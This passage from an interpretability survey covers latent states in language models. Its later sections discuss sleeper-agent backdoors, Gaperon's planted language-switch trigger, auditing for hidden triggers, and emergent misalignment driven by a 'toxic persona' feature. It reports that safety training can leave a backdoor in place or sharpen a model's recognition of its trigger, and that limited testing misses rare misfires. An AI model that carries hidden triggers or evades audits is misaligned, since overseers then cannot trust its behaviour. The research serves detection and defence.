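Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they took the difference between the average activation on sentences that express it and the average on neutral sentences. They shifted the activation along this direction at one of the last eight positions in a passage and measured the effect at the end. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor.

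Low capacity cut the effect of the push by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, the push could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Exactly one factor was low in roughly 26–31% of the cases compared.

A low factor always lowers the predicted effect under the formula, so the useful finding is that the effects of real pushes followed the prediction. However, the measure of each concept is crude because it counts any token that appeared in the concept's sentences and never in the neutral ones. With a few hundred sentences of each kind, some ordinary words will qualify by accident.

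The output's sensitivity was concentrated in very few directions. Shafran and Geva counted them with a formula that gives 3 if three directions share all the sensitivity equally. The median was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions in the residual stream. The other directions can still have weak effects, so these counts are not hard limits. The sensitive directions also change with the context, so a direction that has no effect in one passage may matter in another.

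How much a push changes the output depends mostly on the text. As long as the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. The same was true of random pushes. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because 2.5% of a vocabulary is still thousands of tokens, and they usually hold most of the probability before the push.

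Alignment varied more than one might expect if each concept had a single direction. The researchers calculated the best direction for promoting a concept separately in different passages, and these directions had little in common. A direction from one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

Even within one prompt, pushing at the most sensitive position may not have the largest effect. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed towards green at each position in turn. Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the final position, even though attention still had to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

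These results separate several cases that we can't distinguish with a probe or a single failed push. A held activation may have no capacity to change the next token but plenty to change a later one, so Shafran and Geva also add up the effects over several later positions. A stored concept may have no effect only because the current text doesn't allow one. A **disconnected direction**, such as the value $u$ in the first section, has zero capacity in every context because nothing downstream reads it.

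### Causal probes

If most of what a probe reads has little effect on the model's output, an experimenter can restrict the probe to directions that do affect it. Shafran and Geva call this a causal probe. They average the output's sensitivity over many examples and keep the 128 directions to which it is most sensitive. They then train an ordinary linear probe whose direction must stay within that set.

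Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the sensitive directions contained nearly all the information that the unrestricted probes had used. Steering scores, which combine how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, improved by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. The unrestricted probes had apparently relied on readable but ineffective directions, even though more effective directions were almost as readable.

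Causal probes often did only about as well as the difference between average activations, which requires no search for sensitive directions. They are useful here mainly as evidence that information may still have an effect even when a push along an ordinary probe's direction fails.

### When a small push is misleading

The formula describes only the effect of small changes to the present activation, but a network can respond strongly to a large change even when a small one has no effect. In the first section's gate, the sum is −0.5 without the cue. Adding 0.4 to the sum leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 raises it to 2. The formula therefore gives a capacity of exactly 0 in this case.

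Real models can also have thresholds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when one prompt's activation after the first layer was gradually changed into another's, the output stayed almost the same over long stretches, then changed abruptly. These changes were sharper in larger models and after more training. In Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment, the push had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5.

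Predictions based on small pushes are still useful. Shafran and Geva found that capacity predicted the overall change in the output well over a wide range of push strengths, at least for random directions. But the condition that activates a latent state may lie beyond a threshold that small pushes don't cross.

Adding information and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses it. In a study of medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence on a question had almost no correlation (−0.002) with how much steering helped on that question. Yet erasing the probed concept from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. This was probably because the concept's direction overlapped with others the task needed, so the drop does not show that the model used the concept itself.

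### Directions that change only the model's confidence

Whether a direction has "no effect" also depends on what the experimenter measures. Some directions barely change which token is most likely but change how confident the model is. These directions lie almost entirely in the unembedding's effective nullspace, the part of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

They affect the output through normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the part that the unembedding reads has length 1, and the model adds a perpendicular component of length $\sqrt{3}$ that it doesn't read. The total length becomes $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$, so the rescaling leaves the readable part half as large as it would otherwise have been. All the logits are halved. With three tokens whose logits were 2, 1 and 0, the effect is:

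| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability after | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The ranking is unchanged, but the prediction is less certain. Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that mostly track this part of the residual stream. It calls them nullspace latents, where "latent" means a feature the autoencoder has learned. Removing the directions of one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation scaling, as expected if the pair works through normalisation. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

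Individual neurons can work the same way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B that write mainly to the nullspace and affect the output through normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching off three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Switching off the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss in a version of the model retrained to run without normalisation.

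In Shafran and Geva's terms, these directions do have capacity, because shrinking the logits 2, 1 and 0 changes the first more than the second and leaves the third unchanged. This effect would not show up in the top answer alone. It might not show up in Xun's measure either, which averages the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival. Shrinking the logits reduces that lead when the model is right and reduces the deficit when it is wrong, so the two changes can cancel out in the average.

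## How does latent information reach the place where it is used?

An activation computed at one position can affect a later token only if attention carries it to that token's position. Until then, it stays at its original position in the attention cache, as a key and a value.

### The attention cache as a memory

The keys and values in the cache don't change as the text grows, but each new token brings its own query. If $q_t$ is the query at position $t$ and $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, the attention weight on position $j$ is

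$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}$$

Suppose there are 100 positions, one with a value of 0.8 and the rest with 0. If a query scores 0 with every key, each position gets a weight of 0.01, and the value of 0.8 contributes 0.008. If a later query scores 8 with that position's key and 0 with the others, the position's weight rises to $2981/(2981+99) = 0.97$, and the same value contributes 0.77. This held activation becomes active when a query matches its key.

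The layer at which the network computes something also limits where later tokens can use it. Attention in each layer reads only that layer's keys and values, which reflect what the network had computed at the earlier position by that depth. If the network detects at layer 30 of one token that a text is ironic, later tokens can use that result from layer 31 onwards, but not at layer 10.

### Do models prepare for later tokens?

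During training, a model's score at each position depends only on how well it predicts the next token, so it is not obvious why the model would compute anything that is useful only later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two explanations. Under **pre-caching**, the model computes features for use at later tokens, even though they are irrelevant to the next one. Under **breadcrumbs**, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful at later tokens too.

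Pre-caching is possible because training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors at the later positions that read from them. Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the training signal, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its cache, but it isn't trained to store anything there for later use. The resulting increase in loss measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

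They first built a task that makes preparation worthwhile. At each step the network receives a random number $x_n$. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability $p$ it must instead output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each step and add them up when needed. Networks with ordinary training did this even at $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. Their scaled loss was between 0.003 and 0.10, while that of myopic networks was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

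Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier tokens at all. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Myopic training raised the loss more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although Wu and colleagues retrained existing models for this comparison instead of training new ones from scratch.

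*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger increase in loss, from 2.53 to 3.29, when tiny models were trained myopically on children's stories. The training texts differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-2, but the result shows that even very small models can depend heavily on pre-caching. The models did not seem to need pre-caching to learn grammar, since probes for parts of speech worked about equally well with myopic and ordinary training.

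They call their third explanation circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position also gets computed at others where it has no immediate use. A transformer can therefore hold an activation at a position without any training pressure to store it there.

Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time from a larger model, Gemma 2, and compared the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one. The features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less than others to a linear predictor of the words up to five tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It does suggest that the ability to decode upcoming words is mostly a by-product of predicting the next one. But a model can prepare for later tokens without representing the exact words, for example by tracking which brackets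 are open in code, and the linear predictor could miss this.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepared mainly for the next few tokens when generating text from a simple grammar, but prepared further ahead when they had to find paths.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A rhyming couplet is a useful test because the end of the first line limits how the second can end. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might end the next line with "night", typically about eight tokens after the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict this rhyme word from the activation at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested.

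The researchers tested whether the models used the rhyme information at the line break by replacing the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of completions followed the new rhyme at the best layer (95% interval 48 to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect at any layer, but changing the activation at the last word of the first line worked at every layer. These two models apparently leave the rhyme in the cache at that word and read it from there when needed. The information at the line break can be decoded, but these models don't use it, unless it serves as a backup when the original is missing.

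In Gemma, changing the last word's activation stopped redirecting completions at around layer 30, because attention had already copied the rhyme to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching all five redirected 46% of completions, but patching any one of them, or the top three together, had no measurable effect.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation influences the words before it. In Qwen-3 models, they found features for a planned word such as "accountant" that made the model write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with model size. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

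### A small set of representations that many processes use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude models maintain a small, changing set of representations that the models can report, hold on request and reason with. The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. The Anthropic researchers use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

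They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They tested for five properties that such information is supposed to have. In most of the tests, they swapped two concepts by exchanging the strengths of their directions and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

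| Property | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | The model names rugby |
| Directed modulation | Tell the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copies an unrelated sentence | The lens shows "nine", then "seven" |
| Internal reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
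| Flexible generalization | Ask about France's capital, language and continent, and swap "France" for "China" | All three answers change to fit China |
| Selectivity | Show the model a Spanish passage and swap "Spanish" for "French" | Asked for an author in that language, it names Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continues the passage in Spanish |

The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model outputs. For a better test, the researchers extracted a representation of each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside at the same strength.

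The reasoning result held up fairly well across 50 two-step questions. Swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, whereas both should work at the same depth if the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction. In a couplet, swapping a planned "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word affected the word before it, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition.

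The evidence for flexible generalization is weaker than the example of France suggests. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The failures mostly occurred when the original concept had been weak in the lens.

The selectivity tests also show that the J-space differs from the set of active states. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether or not the swap affected the task. A model could also break lines of text at the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens, so it was using the line length without representing it in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

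Another experiment produced a clear, though artificial, example of a held activation. Researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the "lightning" direction throughout the user's message. The model mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it said what it had detected. About 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers seem to specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. Switching these heads off reduced the rate of such reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when random heads were switched off.

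### What happens without it

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was likely to say next, to avoid blocking its output directly.

Under suppression, the model could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text, tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. Its accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the suppression. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open trivia questions also fell well below what Haiku 4.5 achieves without suppression. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

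The researchers describe the tasks that survive as "automatic", but they acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Multiple-choice knowledge questions survived, for example, while trivia questions did not.

The J-space also has a limited capacity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any one comma. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including animals it had not reached yet. This suggests that it was representing the category rather than remembering each item. A word that drops out of the J-space isn't lost, because its keys and values remain in the cache.

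### Limits of the comparison with the brain

The researchers claim that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace but only some of its structure. In global workspace theory, separate specialised processors compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts back to them through recurrent connections. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and within one run information moves only forward through the layers. Writing tokens and reading them back gives it a kind of loop, but each pass reduces the result to one token.

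Neuroscientists also think that entry is sudden and all-or-nothing in the brain, and they call this ignition. The researchers looked for it in a model by blending the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The researchers say it is unclear whether this reflects the same kind of competition as in the brain.

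Human working memory holds little and fades within seconds, whereas the model's attention can retrieve earlier activations without loss. The closest parallel in the brain is a proposed mechanism that holds some items through temporary changes in synapses, without continuous firing, until a cue reactivates them. Human conscious thought also includes images and other non-verbal content, while the J-space is organised around words. The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

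### A gate or a delivery?

The Anthropic researchers did not establish what brings information into the J-space. The word "workspace" suggests that the information is already in position and a gate lets it in when a task needs it. Mazaheri formulated and tested this idea in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), and Anthropic did not claim it.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contained a table matching four languages to symbols, then a passage in one of those languages, then an instruction. In the example below, the passage is in Japanese, and the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V.

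| Condition | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | A next sentence |
| Report | What language is the passage written in? | Japanese |
| Flexible | What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage? | K |
| Control | Does the passage contain a question mark? | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it? | V |

The instruction comes last, and no position can attend to later ones, so the activations for the table and passage are identical in all five conditions. The task therefore can't change what the model has stored about the passage, only what it computes afterwards.

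The language ranked higher in the lens in the flexible condition than in the control condition, although the model was right 94% of the time in both. Yet a single linear probe could identify the language at the query position, where the model prepares its answer, in all four conditions Mazaheri tested it on (every condition except "supplied"). The probe's accuracy ranged from 57.5% in the control condition to 80.8% in the report condition, compared with 9.0% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

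On its own, the probe result fits the idea of a gate, since the probe can detect the language even when the question is about punctuation. But it does not show that the language was at the query position from the early layers onwards, as a gate would require, because Mazaheri chose the probe's layer based on accuracy on part of the training data.

To find out when information about the passage's language reaches the query position, Mazaheri copied the activation at that position from a run with a passage in another language, one layer at a time. Mazaheri then used the lens to look for the new language three to five layers later. Copying at layer 39 transferred at least 17 times as much information about the new language as copying at any layer below a window in the middle of the model. The attention output at layer 39 produced about 85% of the effect of the whole activation, while the MLP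 output had an opposing effect.

A lens reading taken soon after an early copy may be weak evidence against the gate, because the lens would not detect information behind a closed gate. A better test is to look in later layers, after any gate should have opened. When Mazaheri copied the activation at layer 33, the new language had disappeared by layers 46 to 51. About half of the effect survived when the copy was made at layer 36, and nearly all of it when the copy was made at layer 39. The model's answers showed a similar pattern, with copies up to layer 33 failing to switch them to the symbol for the new language. Whatever is at the query position in the early layers therefore does not determine which language appears there later. Mazaheri thinks the most likely reason is that attention reads the original passage again and replaces the copied language, though other explanations remain possible.

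The figure of 17 depends on how one measures a change in rank. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, moving from 100,000th place to 75,000th counts about a thousand times as much on a percentile scale as moving from 25th to first. On a logarithmic scale, the move from 25th to first counts about 11 times as much as the other. Most of the important changes happen near the top of the ranking, so the window is clear on the logarithmic scale but hidden on the percentile scale.

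The amount of information that attention delivers depends on the task. On the logarithmic scale, the attention output at layer 39 carried about 16 times as much of the language in the flexible condition as in the control condition. In a second model, gemma-4-31B, copied activations also began to redirect answers reliably at about 60% of the model's depth, close to the 56–66% in Qwen. Mazaheri did not test whether attention was responsible in that model.

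Putting the language into a form the lens can read is not enough to change the answer. Copying only the attention output at layer 39 changed the lens reading almost as much as copying the whole activation, but it produced the predicted new answer in 1 of 80 trials, compared with 29 for the whole activation. Replacing that attention output with its average lowered accuracy in the report condition by 2 percentage points, while replacing the whole activation lowered it by 60. The attention output at this layer may therefore also be unnecessary, if other layers can make up for its absence.

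The experiments are evidence against a gate at the query position, but not against one on the route to it. Whatever determines how strongly attention draws on the passage could itself work like a gate. Mazaheri found only modest signs of one at layer 39. A typical head's attention to the passage was 1.9 times as sensitive to the task there as in three comparison layers, but for the most sensitive heads the ratio was only 1.16. It is also unknown which part of the passage the information comes from. Copying the activations of the passage's last twelve tokens transferred almost nothing, probably because the whole passage establishes which language it is in.

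## What happens inside a model when a trigger or further training switches a behaviour on?

When researchers plant a trigger in a model, they know in advance what activates the stored disposition. They can run the same model on inputs with and without the trigger and look for the differences in its activations that change the output.

The best-known examples are sleeper agents, language models that researchers trained to behave badly only after a cue. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In an example from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model behaves normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gives 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. According to another survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could survive training on good examples, on human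 feedback, and against prompts chosen to provoke it. Training against such prompts sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger, so the model looked safe in tests but still had the behaviour.

The trigger clearly changes the model's activations. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that a linear probe could predict from them whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, but left open whether this would work for deception that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

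### From three Latin words to French

Gaperon-8B, an English–French language model, has a harmless trigger that its developers planted during its original training. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the steps between the trigger and the switch to French in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*.

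They scored each run by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The median score was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they replaced the trigger's input vectors with noise, then restored one component at a time to its value from the triggered run. If $S$ is the score, the component's contribution is

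$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{noise}}}{S_{\text{trigger}} - S_{\text{noise}}}$$

For example, if the score is 5.5 for the trigger and −0.9 for noise, a component with 62% recovery would bring the noise score up to about 3.1.

At the first layer, the information is spread over the trigger's nine positions. Restoring all nine recovers the full effect, but restoring only the last recovers very little. Attention heads then gather it into the last position between layers 3 and 7. No head contributes more than about 3%, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, none of the 128 heads they examined had a noticeable effect.

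Shuffling whole words made much less difference:

| Order of the three words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as planted) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The researchers suggest that the heads first combine tokens into words and then add the words together. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so this would explain why several orders work, but not the result in the last row, where the order is reversed to C B A. They think reversal may put the words in positions that later heads aren't adapted to. A single misplaced word can't be the cause, because each word has the same position in an order that works: C is first in C A B, B is second in A B C, and A is last in B C A.

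From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position, and almost no component adds to it. The one possible exception is the attention output at layer 17, which recovers 22% of the effect on average but varies so much between prompts that its role is unclear. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into higher logits for French words and recovers about 62% of the effect. In this report's terms, the trigger activates a stored disposition early in the run, and the result is mostly a held activation until the last layer uses it.

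To test whether the signal depends on this one position, the researchers replaced the whole state there, one layer at a time. Replacing it at any layer removed the effect. This is unsurprising in the last layers, because the model predicts the next token from this position, and replacing its state disrupts much else. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because later attention heads could still have read the Latin words in the text and rebuilt the signal, but they didn't. In Mazaheri's experiments on identifying a passage's language, by contrast, attention apparently did return to the passage in the middle layers.

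Noise can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the trigger. In 6 of 10 test cases, it made Gaperon produce repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words instead of adding noise. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect with word replacement but only 1% with noise, so the estimate of exactly where the signal forms depends on the method.

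### Is the signal hidden from language probes?

Probes trained to tell French from English mostly classify the text as English while the signal passes through the middle layers, and switch to French only at the very end. The same probes recognise ordinary French text at every layer. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally distinguishes the two languages, so a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it.

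But they also report a problem with this interpretation. The natural French direction, which they calculated as the average difference between French and English sentences, was well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions, so there is, in the paper's words, "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

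The probe results are inconclusive because each probe was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences. With so few examples, many directions would work equally well, and a probe could easily find one that doesn't pick up the trigger's signal. But the patching results don't depend on the probes, and they show that something at the last position is necessary for the switch to French even while the probes indicate English.

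A companion study of the same family of models found that the trigger relies partly on parts of the model that ordinary French also uses. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the two lists. If two lists of ten share $n$ heads, it equals

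$$J = \frac{n}{20 - n}$$

The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and both languages, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. For randomly chosen heads, the expected value is below 0.01.

Removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, perhaps because they saw so much French in training that it is close to a default language. So although the French trigger activates many of the usual heads, the larger models may not need them to predict French.

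In both studies, the signal forms early, in roughly the first quarter of the model. The results for later layers are harder to reconcile. Three of the shared French heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that added to the signal. The studies used different controls and measured different outputs, so either result may depend on the method. Both studies examined harmless language switches, and a trigger for harmful behaviour might work differently.

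### How silent is a behaviour without its trigger?

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, tested 75 small sleeper agents, each meant to repeat a hostile phrase when a prompt began with one tag (the trigger) but not when it began with another. On 1,000 prompts with the non-trigger tag, 59 of the models never produced the phrase, and the other 16 produced it at most five times. With the trigger, every model produced it on at least 94% of prompts.

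Zero out of 1,000 is still compatible with a low rate. If a model produced the phrase on 0.3% of clean prompts, the chance of seeing it nowhere in 1,000 would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

A model used a million times a day could therefore pass this test and still misfire on up to about 3,000 of those uses. The limit of five matches the researchers' standard, which allowed a model to misfire on at most 0.5% of clean prompts. The clean tag may also have helped to keep the behaviour off, so the results might not hold for prompts with no tag.

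The same study looked for the part of the weights that produces the phrase. The researchers had confined the further training to small added modules, so they could switch off the modules' units individually. They looked for a set of units where switching off the set stopped the phrase completely and keeping only that set preserved it. When the modules covered all layers of a Gemma model, the median set contained 3.4% of the units. Switching off the set left the model about as good at following instructions as one trained without the trigger.

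This looks like the kind of discrete stored item that Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted a network could have. But in a version where the researchers had confined the behaviour to known units, they found signs that several different sets of units could each produce it. So a small set that passes both tests may not be the only one. The search also required examples containing the trigger, which an outside auditor wouldn't have.

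### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for prompts on which a model's activations are unusual. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a second model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. For any new prompt $x$, they then measure how far the two models disagree:

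$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in layer $\ell$. The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, because their cosine is then 1.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One model was a sleeper agent whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". A group of prompts about being deployed, such as "you are now deployed", scored highest, although none of them triggered the behaviour. Another model would quote the villain Voldemort if a user sounded obsessed with the Harry Potter series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about 3 above. A third model's behaviour required two conditions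 together, and prompts that met only one also stood out.

One explanation is that related prompts partly activate the stored disposition, though not enough to change what the model writes. But the scores show only that the suspect model processes these prompts in a way the copy didn't learn. The researchers had also trained the Harry Potter model to answer near misses normally, and that training alone could have changed its activations on related prompts.

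The method ranks prompts, but the auditor still has to work out the trigger. Even for the sleeper agent, the top ten scored only 0.34 for quality, where 1 is ideal, though a random order would score about 0.01. A few of the 518 groups were also written to be close to known triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no related prompts to find. Two of the models had such a trigger, which made them comply with dangerous requests. For these models, the top-ranked prompts were largely requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the string.

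### When further training is the condition

Further training, or fine-tuning, can also switch on a behaviour, sometimes one that is absent from the training examples. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when someone asked it for ways to make money quickly.

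Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined what such training changes inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from text like that used in the model's original training. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They steered the model along each feature to see which changed its behaviour.

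The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several other features that affected misalignment were related to sarcasm. The researchers think that the model learned to represent many kinds of character during its original training, and that making a bad character more active is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly in other situations.

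The toxic persona feature is a stronger candidate for a latent state than the direction that Kassem and colleagues activated by steering, because it also responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that ask the model to adopt a persona. A user can type such a prompt, so this condition can occur in ordinary use of the model. Fine-tuning is not such a condition, because it produces a different network. Under the working definition, the original model has a stored disposition to represent toxic personas, but not necessarily one to give criminal advice to anyone who asks about money.

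The feature can become more active before tests detect any misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad examples, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up about 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code. The feature was also more active than normal in a model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

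This may be a useful early warning, but a rise in activity is weak evidence of an effect unless researchers already know what the feature does. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They chose about 30 features per model whose activity had changed and whose descriptions seemed relevant, but only 20% of these caused misalignment when steered. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict how well steering worked. In one Gemma model, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. A feature steered at a chosen strength may therefore have a larger effect than it has in the fine-tuned model.

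### Was the structure there beforehand?

A feature that becomes more active during fine-tuning might be a by-product of the change in behaviour rather than part of what produces it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by choosing directions in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because only the introduction changed, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, including code and sports, four directions captured most of the difference. The directions from different areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

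Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations, or added them, at different stages:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model, no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

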